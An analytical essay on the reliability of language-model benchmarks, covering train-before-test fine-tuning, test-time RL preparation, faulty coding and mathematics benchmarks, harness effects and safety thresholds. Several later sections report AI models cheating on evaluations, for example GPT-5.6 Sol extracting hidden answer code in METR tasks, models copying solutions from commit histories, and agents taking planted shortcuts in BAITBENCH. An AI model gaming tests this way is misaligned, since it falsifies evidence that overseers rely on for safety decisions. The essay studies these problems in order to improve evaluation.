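The researchers started with the 37 benchmarks in a widely used testing package that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that require longer written answers, because these take a lot of computing and are too hard for the smallest models. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. They also dropped one whose ranking conflicted with those of nearly all other benchmarks, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. Excluding the five probably makes train-before-test look better than it should, while excluding the outlier makes direct evaluation look better.

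The 24 remaining benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Some are base models and others are instruction-tuned. For each model and benchmark, the researchers took these steps:

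1. They took up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set and kept separate validation examples for choosing between versions of the model.
2. They fine-tuned the model for five passes through the training data, once at each of three learning rates. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.
3. They kept the version with the best validation score. For instruction-tuned models, they also tried the data with and without chat formatting.
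4. They ran this version on the test set, without any solved examples in the prompt.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination. The training data and the settings the researchers tried were the same across models, but the final learning rate could differ. When fine-tuning didn't help, which happened mostly with very small models, they used the original score.

### Kendall's tau

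To measure how well two rankings agree, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If *C* is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and *D* the number on which they disagree, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs of models, the benchmarks agree on four and disagree on two (A and B, C and D), so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If fine-tuning changes the second ranking to A, B, D, C, the benchmarks disagree only on C and D, and τ rises to 0.67. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

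The share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2. With 61 models, which form 1,830 pairs, that is about 440 pairs (24%) at a τ of 0.52 and about 220 (12%) at 0.76.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues found that the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after identical fine-tuning. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

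Average agreement with the other benchmarks rose most for NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions, from 0.23 to 0.74. Before fine-tuning, its ranking was almost unrelated to the one on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing (τ = −0.04). Afterwards τ was 0.75. Agreement also rose between benchmarks of the same kind, from 0.54 to 0.75 for language understanding and from 0.55 to 0.84 for mathematics, though the mathematics figures come from a single pair, GSM8K and MathQA.

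Putting five solved examples into the prompt, a milder form of preparation, raised average agreement only to 0.61. Chance differences between close models don't explain the result, because agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly.

A more serious limitation is the range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Almost any sensible test will rank the largest model above the smallest. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups of similar size and within model families. The table gives the average τ for some of these groups.

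| Models compared | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement in every group, but the benchmarks still disagreed on 36% of pairs among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. People choosing a model usually have a fixed budget and compare models of about the same size. For them, the ranking on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another much less well than the overall figure of 0.76 suggests. Some groups contain only a handful of models, so their figures are rough.

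### Predicting text and doing tasks

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower value is better. It has fallen out of favour for comparing models because a model that predicts text better often doesn't score higher on tasks.

Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and research paper abstracts, all from 2025. The models came out before then, so they could not have seen these texts in pretraining. The researchers left out the Gemma models because the testing software cut long documents into pieces without the starting marker that Gemma needs, which made Gemma 7B look far worse than the much smaller Pythia 410M.

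Under direct evaluation, the average τ between a perplexity ranking and a benchmark ranking was 0.48. When the researchers fine-tuned the models before both measurements, the average rose to 0.74, about the same as between two ordinary benchmarks.

They also compared perplexity before any fine-tuning with benchmark scores after it. For base models, τ was 0.78, so a developer looking for the base model that will adapt best could start with perplexity, since measuring it takes much less compute than fine-tuning every candidate. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise task scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

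### A table with one underlying factor

The scores form a table with 61 rows, one for each model, and 24 columns, one for each benchmark. In the simplest possible table, each model has a single strength *a*, and its score on a benchmark is

score = *m* + *a* · *b*,

where *m* is the average score on that benchmark and *b* is how strongly the benchmark responds to differences in strength. Suppose three models have strengths of −1, 0 and 1. On an easy benchmark with *m* = 70 and *b* = 5, they score 65, 70 and 75. On a hard one with *m* = 40 and *b* = 15, they score 25, 40 and 55. Anyone who knows *m* and *b* can work out a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other. Once the averages are subtracted, mathematicians call such a table rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same row.

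Real tables only come close to this. Principal component analysis finds the factor that explains the most variation in scores, then the one that explains the most of what remains, and so on. Under direct evaluation, the first factor explained 70% of the variation and the second 13%. After identical fine-tuning, they explained 86% and 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first factor's share rose from 74% to 93%.

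These percentages also depend on the range of model sizes. A few very weak models add a lot of variation, nearly all of it in overall strength. In the Yi family, whose models used similar amounts of compute, the leading factor explained only 67% of the variation after fine-tuning.

### Ability, compute or fine-tuning

Pretraining compute is the obvious candidate for the underlying factor. Among models with published token counts, compute varies more than 5,000-fold, and scores on the factor rise with it. The weak agreement among the Yi models also fits this explanation. Models of similar size can differ a lot in compute, which may be why benchmarks still agreed fairly well among models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B, for example, used about six times as much compute as Pythia 2.8B.

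Compute does not fully explain the factor. Gemma 2 9B scored higher on it than Llama 3 8B, although its estimated compute was about 40% lower. Zhang's blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* lists data quality, architecture and training methods as other possible influences and treats the nature of the factor as an open question. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, also said the factor's interpretation "remains open to debate".

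A factor that rises with compute could still be a general ability to learn tasks, since more compute may produce that ability. But agreement between benchmarks can't establish that the factor is such an ability, because the benchmarks may share a weakness, such as their reliance on multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning might also have created the common order. The perplexity result is good evidence against this, because the researchers could largely predict the order of the base models before fine-tuning them. But fine-tuning may still have removed real differences. Suppose a model knows more medicine than its competitors because it was trained on medical textbooks. If every competitor then trains on 50,000 medical questions, the model may lose some of that lead, along with any advantage from having practised the question format. Zhang and colleagues regard the variety that disappeared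 from the rankings as an artefact of unequal exposure to benchmark material, but their experiment can't separate this exposure from real specialisation.

### Preparation without a training set

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026) propose a way around this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They work at the Technical University of Munich, independently of the Tübingen group.

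The researchers first fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public collections of reasoning problems, and tested them on MATH500. Accuracy varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. An evaluator who picks the collection can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between many competing models.

Their own method uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

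1. The model practises on one item with a known answer. It makes many attempts and receives a reward for the correct ones, which teaches it what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct for the purpose of the reward.

Suppose 15 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, nine give 14, and the rest give various other answers. The model then receives a reward for answering 12. If the right answer is 14, the training reinforces a mistake. The method therefore works only if, on most questions, the model already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

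The single labelled item can be essential. When Wang and Heckel left it out for a small Qwen model on a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. Every attempt then agreed with the majority and received the reward, but only 25% of its answers were correct.

Because the second stage uses the test questions, a model might adapt to those particular questions. To check this, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same. Swapping the single labelled item for another changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. The method also made rankings on different benchmarks agree more, much as supervised fine-tuning did. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA (a different measure from Kendall's tau) rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

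The new method is also faster. For a model with 600 million parameters on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised preparation and testing took 32 times as long. But it doesn't suit tasks such as writing programs, because two correct programs can look completely different, so a vote between them isn't very informative.

### Reasoning models and their base models

Wang and Heckel applied their method to reasoning models, which developers make by training a base model further on step-by-step problem solving. In published results, the reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 27.07 points. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models in the same way, the gap almost vanished, and the base model scored higher than several of its variants.

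They conclude that much of the reported progress in reasoning comes from familiarity with the task. Their method supports this conclusion better than ordinary fine-tuning would, because ordinary fine-tuning can teach mathematics as well as a format. The base model received one correct answer and otherwise learned only from its own attempts, so it must already have had most of what it needed.

One variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, a technique called distillation. Its lead suggests that learning from a stronger model can add something that fine-tuning alone does not bring out. The lead is also evidence that identical fine-tuning doesn't make all models equal.

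The 27-point figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because Wang and Heckel measured only the later scores themselves. They took the original scores from other papers, whose test conditions may have differed from theirs. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a variant called Oat-Zero illustrate this problem.

| Benchmark and condition | Base model | Reasoning variant | Gap in points |
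|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, as published | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.4 |
| MATH500, after preparation | 40.5% | 46.3% | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench, as published | 0.1% | 14.7% | 14.6 |
| OlympiadBench, after preparation | 9.6% | 12.5% | 2.9 |

The variant's scores fell after preparation, so either the extra training harmed it or the new test conditions were less favourable. The researchers also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. But different test conditions are unlikely to explain why the base model's score rose from almost nothing to 40.5%.

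People also disagree about what counts as reasoning ability. A base model that finds the right answer in three out of ten attempts has the ability in some sense, and reinforcement learning may only make it find that answer more often. Someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt will still see an improvement.

### A clinical benchmark

The same problem can make a model look unfit for a specialist task. MIMIC-CDM tests whether a model can diagnose a patient from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. It has no training set, and building one would require expensive work by doctors. Wang and Heckel prepared their models with four labelled cases, one for each possible diagnosis, instead of the usual one.

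Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma for medical use, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as the doctors in an earlier study. The initial scores were probably low partly because of how the models worded their answers, since the scoring program accepted a diagnosis only if the wording matched exactly.

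The result doesn't show that these models can replace doctors, because the models received all the relevant information at once and chose among four diseases, while a doctor has to decide which tests to order. The benchmark has a version in which the model must ask for information step by step, but the researchers did not try it. Still, a hospital that rejected a model because of its first score might have made a mistake, since some training on a few labelled cases could have made the model much more accurate.

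### Potential and performance as released

The main objection to train-before-test is that most people use a model without adapting it, so its direct score matters more to them. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues dismissed this objection, arguing that practitioners usually adapt models to their own task, which makes direct scores irrelevant. In the final version, they make the more modest claim that train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, and that it complements direct evaluation without replacing it.

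This narrower claim is easier to defend. Potential matters to people who plan to fine-tune a finished model and to developers deciding which version of an unfinished model to keep training. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, describes how adding instruction data too early can raise a base model's scores but reduce what later training can achieve. The developers therefore judged intermediate versions partly by how they performed after a small amount of fine-tuning. However, the finished model had the same rank among four base models before and after identical fine-tuning, so direct scores are not always misleading.

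Models' potential on multiple-choice tests may also differ from their potential on other tasks. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' accuracy on common knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with how well they answered HealthBench's open-ended health questions after instruction tuning. This doesn't contradict the Tübingen findings, because the knowledge scores came from direct evaluation. But only two of the 24 Tübingen benchmarks required models to write an answer, so there is little evidence about how well their rankings apply to open-ended work.

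Another objection is cost. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one would hold on the others. This works for choosing between a small and a large model, but rankings of similarly sized models agree little across benchmarks, so an evaluator comparing two of them would still need several. Where agreement is higher, a combined ranking should also be less sensitive to the choice of tasks, which would ease the trade-off Zhang and Hardt found between diversity and stability.

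Some benchmarks lack training data, so the researchers recommend that designers publish some with every new benchmark. This would also settle which data to use, but it would give developers a new target. They could include the published data in pretraining, which should bring little advantage if everyone trains on them anyway, or they could adjust their models to respond especially well to the official fine-tuning procedure. Goodhart's law would then apply to measures of potential as well. The Munich method gives evaluators less room to choose favourable data, but they still have to choose the number of training steps, the learning rate and the maximum answer length.

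Many commercial developers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models freely. Zhang and colleagues consider this the companies' problem and hope that train-before-test will give them a reason to make fine-tuning easier. A company whose model leads under direct evaluation has little reason to do so, since identical fine-tuning could only confirm or reduce its lead. Both methods have so far ranked only fairly small open models, none above 14 billion parameters in the Tübingen study. Evaluators comparing the leading closed systems still depend mostly on direct scores.

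## Audits and conflicting scores in the evaluation of frontier models

Published scores of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, come almost entirely from direct evaluation. In 2026, several well-known scores turned out to be unreliable or to depend on a choice the evaluator made. Some benchmarks had faulty items, and some had solutions that the models had seen in training. Other scores depended on how much the model could remember during the test or on how the evaluator counted cheating.

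None of these cases isolates training on the test task, because nobody compared the same models before and after equal preparation.

### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model reads the report and the code and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests, and the model gets credit only if the fix passes all of them. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed the faulty ones they found.

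In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test, for example, looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked features that the bug report did not describe.

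The auditors picked tasks that a model often failed, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, an honest solver could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

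The same audit found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the software version that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of the original fix or the task description for some tasks. This shows that their training data included some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

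OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% broken tasks applies to the whole benchmark because the filter checked every task, though it may have missed some faults.

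Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 482 tasks without a confirmed fault and all 69 with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or incomplete instructions.

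The model may have guessed the hidden requirements or had access to the solutions, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record changes to the code. A model can exploit this flaw in the test setup without having seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, so the newer audit is mainly evidence of faulty tasks.

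*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would have to disclose audit results, hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would help, but it depends on how auditors choose the subset. If they look for faults only among the tasks one model failed, removing the faulty ones helps that model more than a rival that failed other tasks. OpenAI's first audit had this bias because it covered only tasks that o3 struggled with.

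### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private. The hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The final figure was 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven.

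This is a clear case of bad items. If all 19 errors in Tier 4 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62%. A model able to solve 90% of the problems would have scored about 56%, and one able to solve 10% would have scored about 6%. The errors would have shrunk the gap between the two models from 80 points to 50 but left their order unchanged, much as random label errors can in image classification.

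OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98% on Tier 4, which means it failed only one of the corrected problems. On the original set, the same model might have scored only about 61%. Anyone who compares scores from the two versions may therefore mistake corrections to the test for progress in the models.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This gave the company a better opportunity to prepare than its competitors had, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on those problems or on similar ones.

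### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what information the model keeps from one action to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

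| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest setting than it did at maximum effort with the standard harness.

An older model had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. The official harness had discarded its reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages once the conversation became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step.

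Astra's scores differ because they were measured with different harnesses, both of which are reasonable choices. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the adapter is closer to the way OpenAI's products work. The mistake is to compare scores across the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

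Familiarity may also affect the scores. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the standard harness is unfamiliar to them, as MMLU's lettered options may have been to older language models. But the adapter also gives Astra information that the standard harness does not, and the two effects cannot be separated using the scores.

### Time horizons and cheating

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol.

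| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

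Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Excluding all such attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

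The scores here again differ because of a measurement choice, and because the model could exploit its test environments. The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Applying the same rule to every model does not make the comparison fair if some cheat more than others. Suppose two models could each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, but one cheats on a random 10% of tasks and the other on half. If cheating counts as failure, they score 54% and 30%, although they are equally able.

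Real models seem to differ this much. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. The rates depend on the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarises a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, in which Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%.

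Data that the model never sees can expose some kinds of cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents small machine learning problems with an optional shortcut. In one problem, the same users appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a user's past results instead of learning the general pattern. This raises the public score but fails on new users. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating. In the two problems that asked for numerical predictions, every run classified as cheating did worse on the hidden data, and the typical drop was more than 80 times as large as in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't independent proof that they were right.

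An explicit rule against such shortcuts reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Prasad and colleagues built the shortcuts into the data, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary research, but they do show that a score an agent reports for its own work needs a separate check.

### Training data chosen to match benchmarks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows more directly that developers can raise scores by preparing for a benchmark. The researchers selected web documents to match ten benchmarks. They measured how closely a sample of documents resembled examples from the benchmarks' training sets, trained a simple program to recognise similar documents, and kept the tenth of the text that the program scored highest.

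Models trained on this text needed much less compute to reach the same scores on the ten benchmarks. The researchers also tested whether the advantage carried over to 39 other benchmarks. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters.

| How the researchers selected the data | The ten benchmarks | The 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
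| DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Of the three models, the one prepared for the ten benchmarks ranked first on them and last on the others, so a reader who saw only those ten scores would have chosen the weakest model for the remaining tasks.

Leaked test items do not explain the advantage. Selecting documents to resemble the test sets instead of the training sets made almost no difference, and removing copies of test items from the web text lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. The researchers argue that developers who repeatedly choose training data based on benchmark results are also selecting data that resembles the benchmarks, though more slowly and even if they don't intend to.

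The result may not apply fully to frontier models. As the training budget grew, keeping more of the web text worked best, which suggests that narrow selection helps large models less. The experiment also did not test whether the advantage remains after the training that usually follows pretraining. It shows that the practice works, but not how much it contributes to any frontier model's score.

### Problems nobody had solved

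Some recent results are hard to explain by familiarity with tests. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose problems he considered difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

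Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra could not have learned the solutions in training, because none was known. Skill with the format alone would not have been enough, because the program checks every step. Practice in Lean and research mathematics probably helped, but if it enables a model to solve new problems of this kind, it has taught the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

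Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the open problems at least once. It solved the original two on every attempt, six for one and four for the other, so its success on those was not luck. It solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts.

Requiring a Lean proof may hide some successes. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a known result from scratch.

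Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence against familiarity, because a developer could train a model on similar puzzle games, including the public ones, without seeing any of the test games. A difference in memory settings can't explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% under one harness, since those settings stayed the same.

### Five claims that a score may support

People use published scores to support five kinds of claim: that a model has reached a certain level, that it is better than another, that models are improving at a certain rate, that a model lacks an ability, and that it is below a safety threshold. An error can invalidate one of these claims without affecting another.

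Bad items and the choice of harness directly threaten claims about a model's level of performance, such as "this model solves 80% of coding tasks". Even a correct average may be of little use for predicting performance on a new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A user cannot tell from that figure which problems the model will solve, and it is a poor guide to results on other mathematics tests.

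One proposal is to rate tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of science, and give each model a profile on the same scales. A model that reaches only level 2 in an ability will probably fail a task that demands level 4. On new benchmarks, this method predicted success on individual tasks better than the alternatives it was tested against.

One of the scales rates how unusual a task is, because models may do well on common tasks from memory. A language model assigns the ratings, though, and they can't account for what a particular developer put into the training data.

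Errors that affect every model alike do little harm to a ranking, but unequal preparation, different harnesses and unequal rates of cheating can all reverse it. So can the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index of capabilities, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Anthropic's models have done relatively well on software engineering for several generations. They may be better at it, or Anthropic may have prepared them more for such tests. Without equal preparation, the scores don't show which explanation is right.

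Faulty test items that stay the same can distort the size of an improvement, but they are unlikely to make scores rise when models have not improved. SWE-bench Pro had the same faults throughout the eight months in which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Trends are more likely to mislead when something else changes over time, such as the version of the test, the harness or the amount of preparation. In the study of 56 language models, greater preparation accounted for almost all of the newer models' lead at equal compute.

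Contamination will also become a problem for FrontierMath Erdős as people publish solutions. Epoch AI plans to correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

A low score shows that a model failed under particular conditions, which doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost unable to play ARC-AGI-3's games until OpenAI changed two settings. On FrontierMath Erdős, each of Astra's successes on the three additional problems cost more than the standard budget of $300. The two benchmark scores of 0% for Claude models therefore don't show that those models could never solve any of the problems. Lack of preparation can also lead to a low score, since small models that scored at chance on MMLU did better after fine-tuning.

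### Safety thresholds

Some developers define thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise additional protection once a model reaches them. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework and acknowledges that benchmark results inform its decisions under it. Anyone who says a model is below a threshold is making a strict claim that it lacks an ability, so they have to show the most the model could do. An ordinary score only shows what the model did in one test.

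When a company uses a test to decide whether a model needs safeguards, a score that is too high may lead to unnecessary precautions, whereas a score that is too low may lead the company to release a dangerous model without protection. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 50% on a test in which 30% of the tasks reject every correct answer. A model able to solve 65% of the sound tasks would score 45.5%, and the company would wrongly treat it as safe. The same faulty tasks would not change a ranking of models if they affected all models equally.

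A model that has practised for the test gains an unfair advantage in a ranking over one that has not, but in a safety test the unprepared model is the greater concern, because later fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the test missed. This risk also applies to closed models if the company offers fine-tuning or someone steals the parameters. The developer can check for such abilities by fine-tuning the model before the test.

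Fine-tuning can also exaggerate the danger, because it may teach the model an ability it did not have. The result is still relevant if an attacker could obtain the same data and computing power. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers to guard against and prepare the model about as well as those attackers could. Settings, tools and budgets raise the same problem. For a safety threshold, Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would be more informative than its 62.7%, because a user can enable the memory settings that produced the higher score.

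METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to set an upper limit. The confidence interval for the estimate without cheating attempts extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR nevertheless concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

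The conclusion may well be right, but both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The other benchmarks may also contain errors, and a past trend can't rule out the sudden improvement that a safety test is supposed to detect. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
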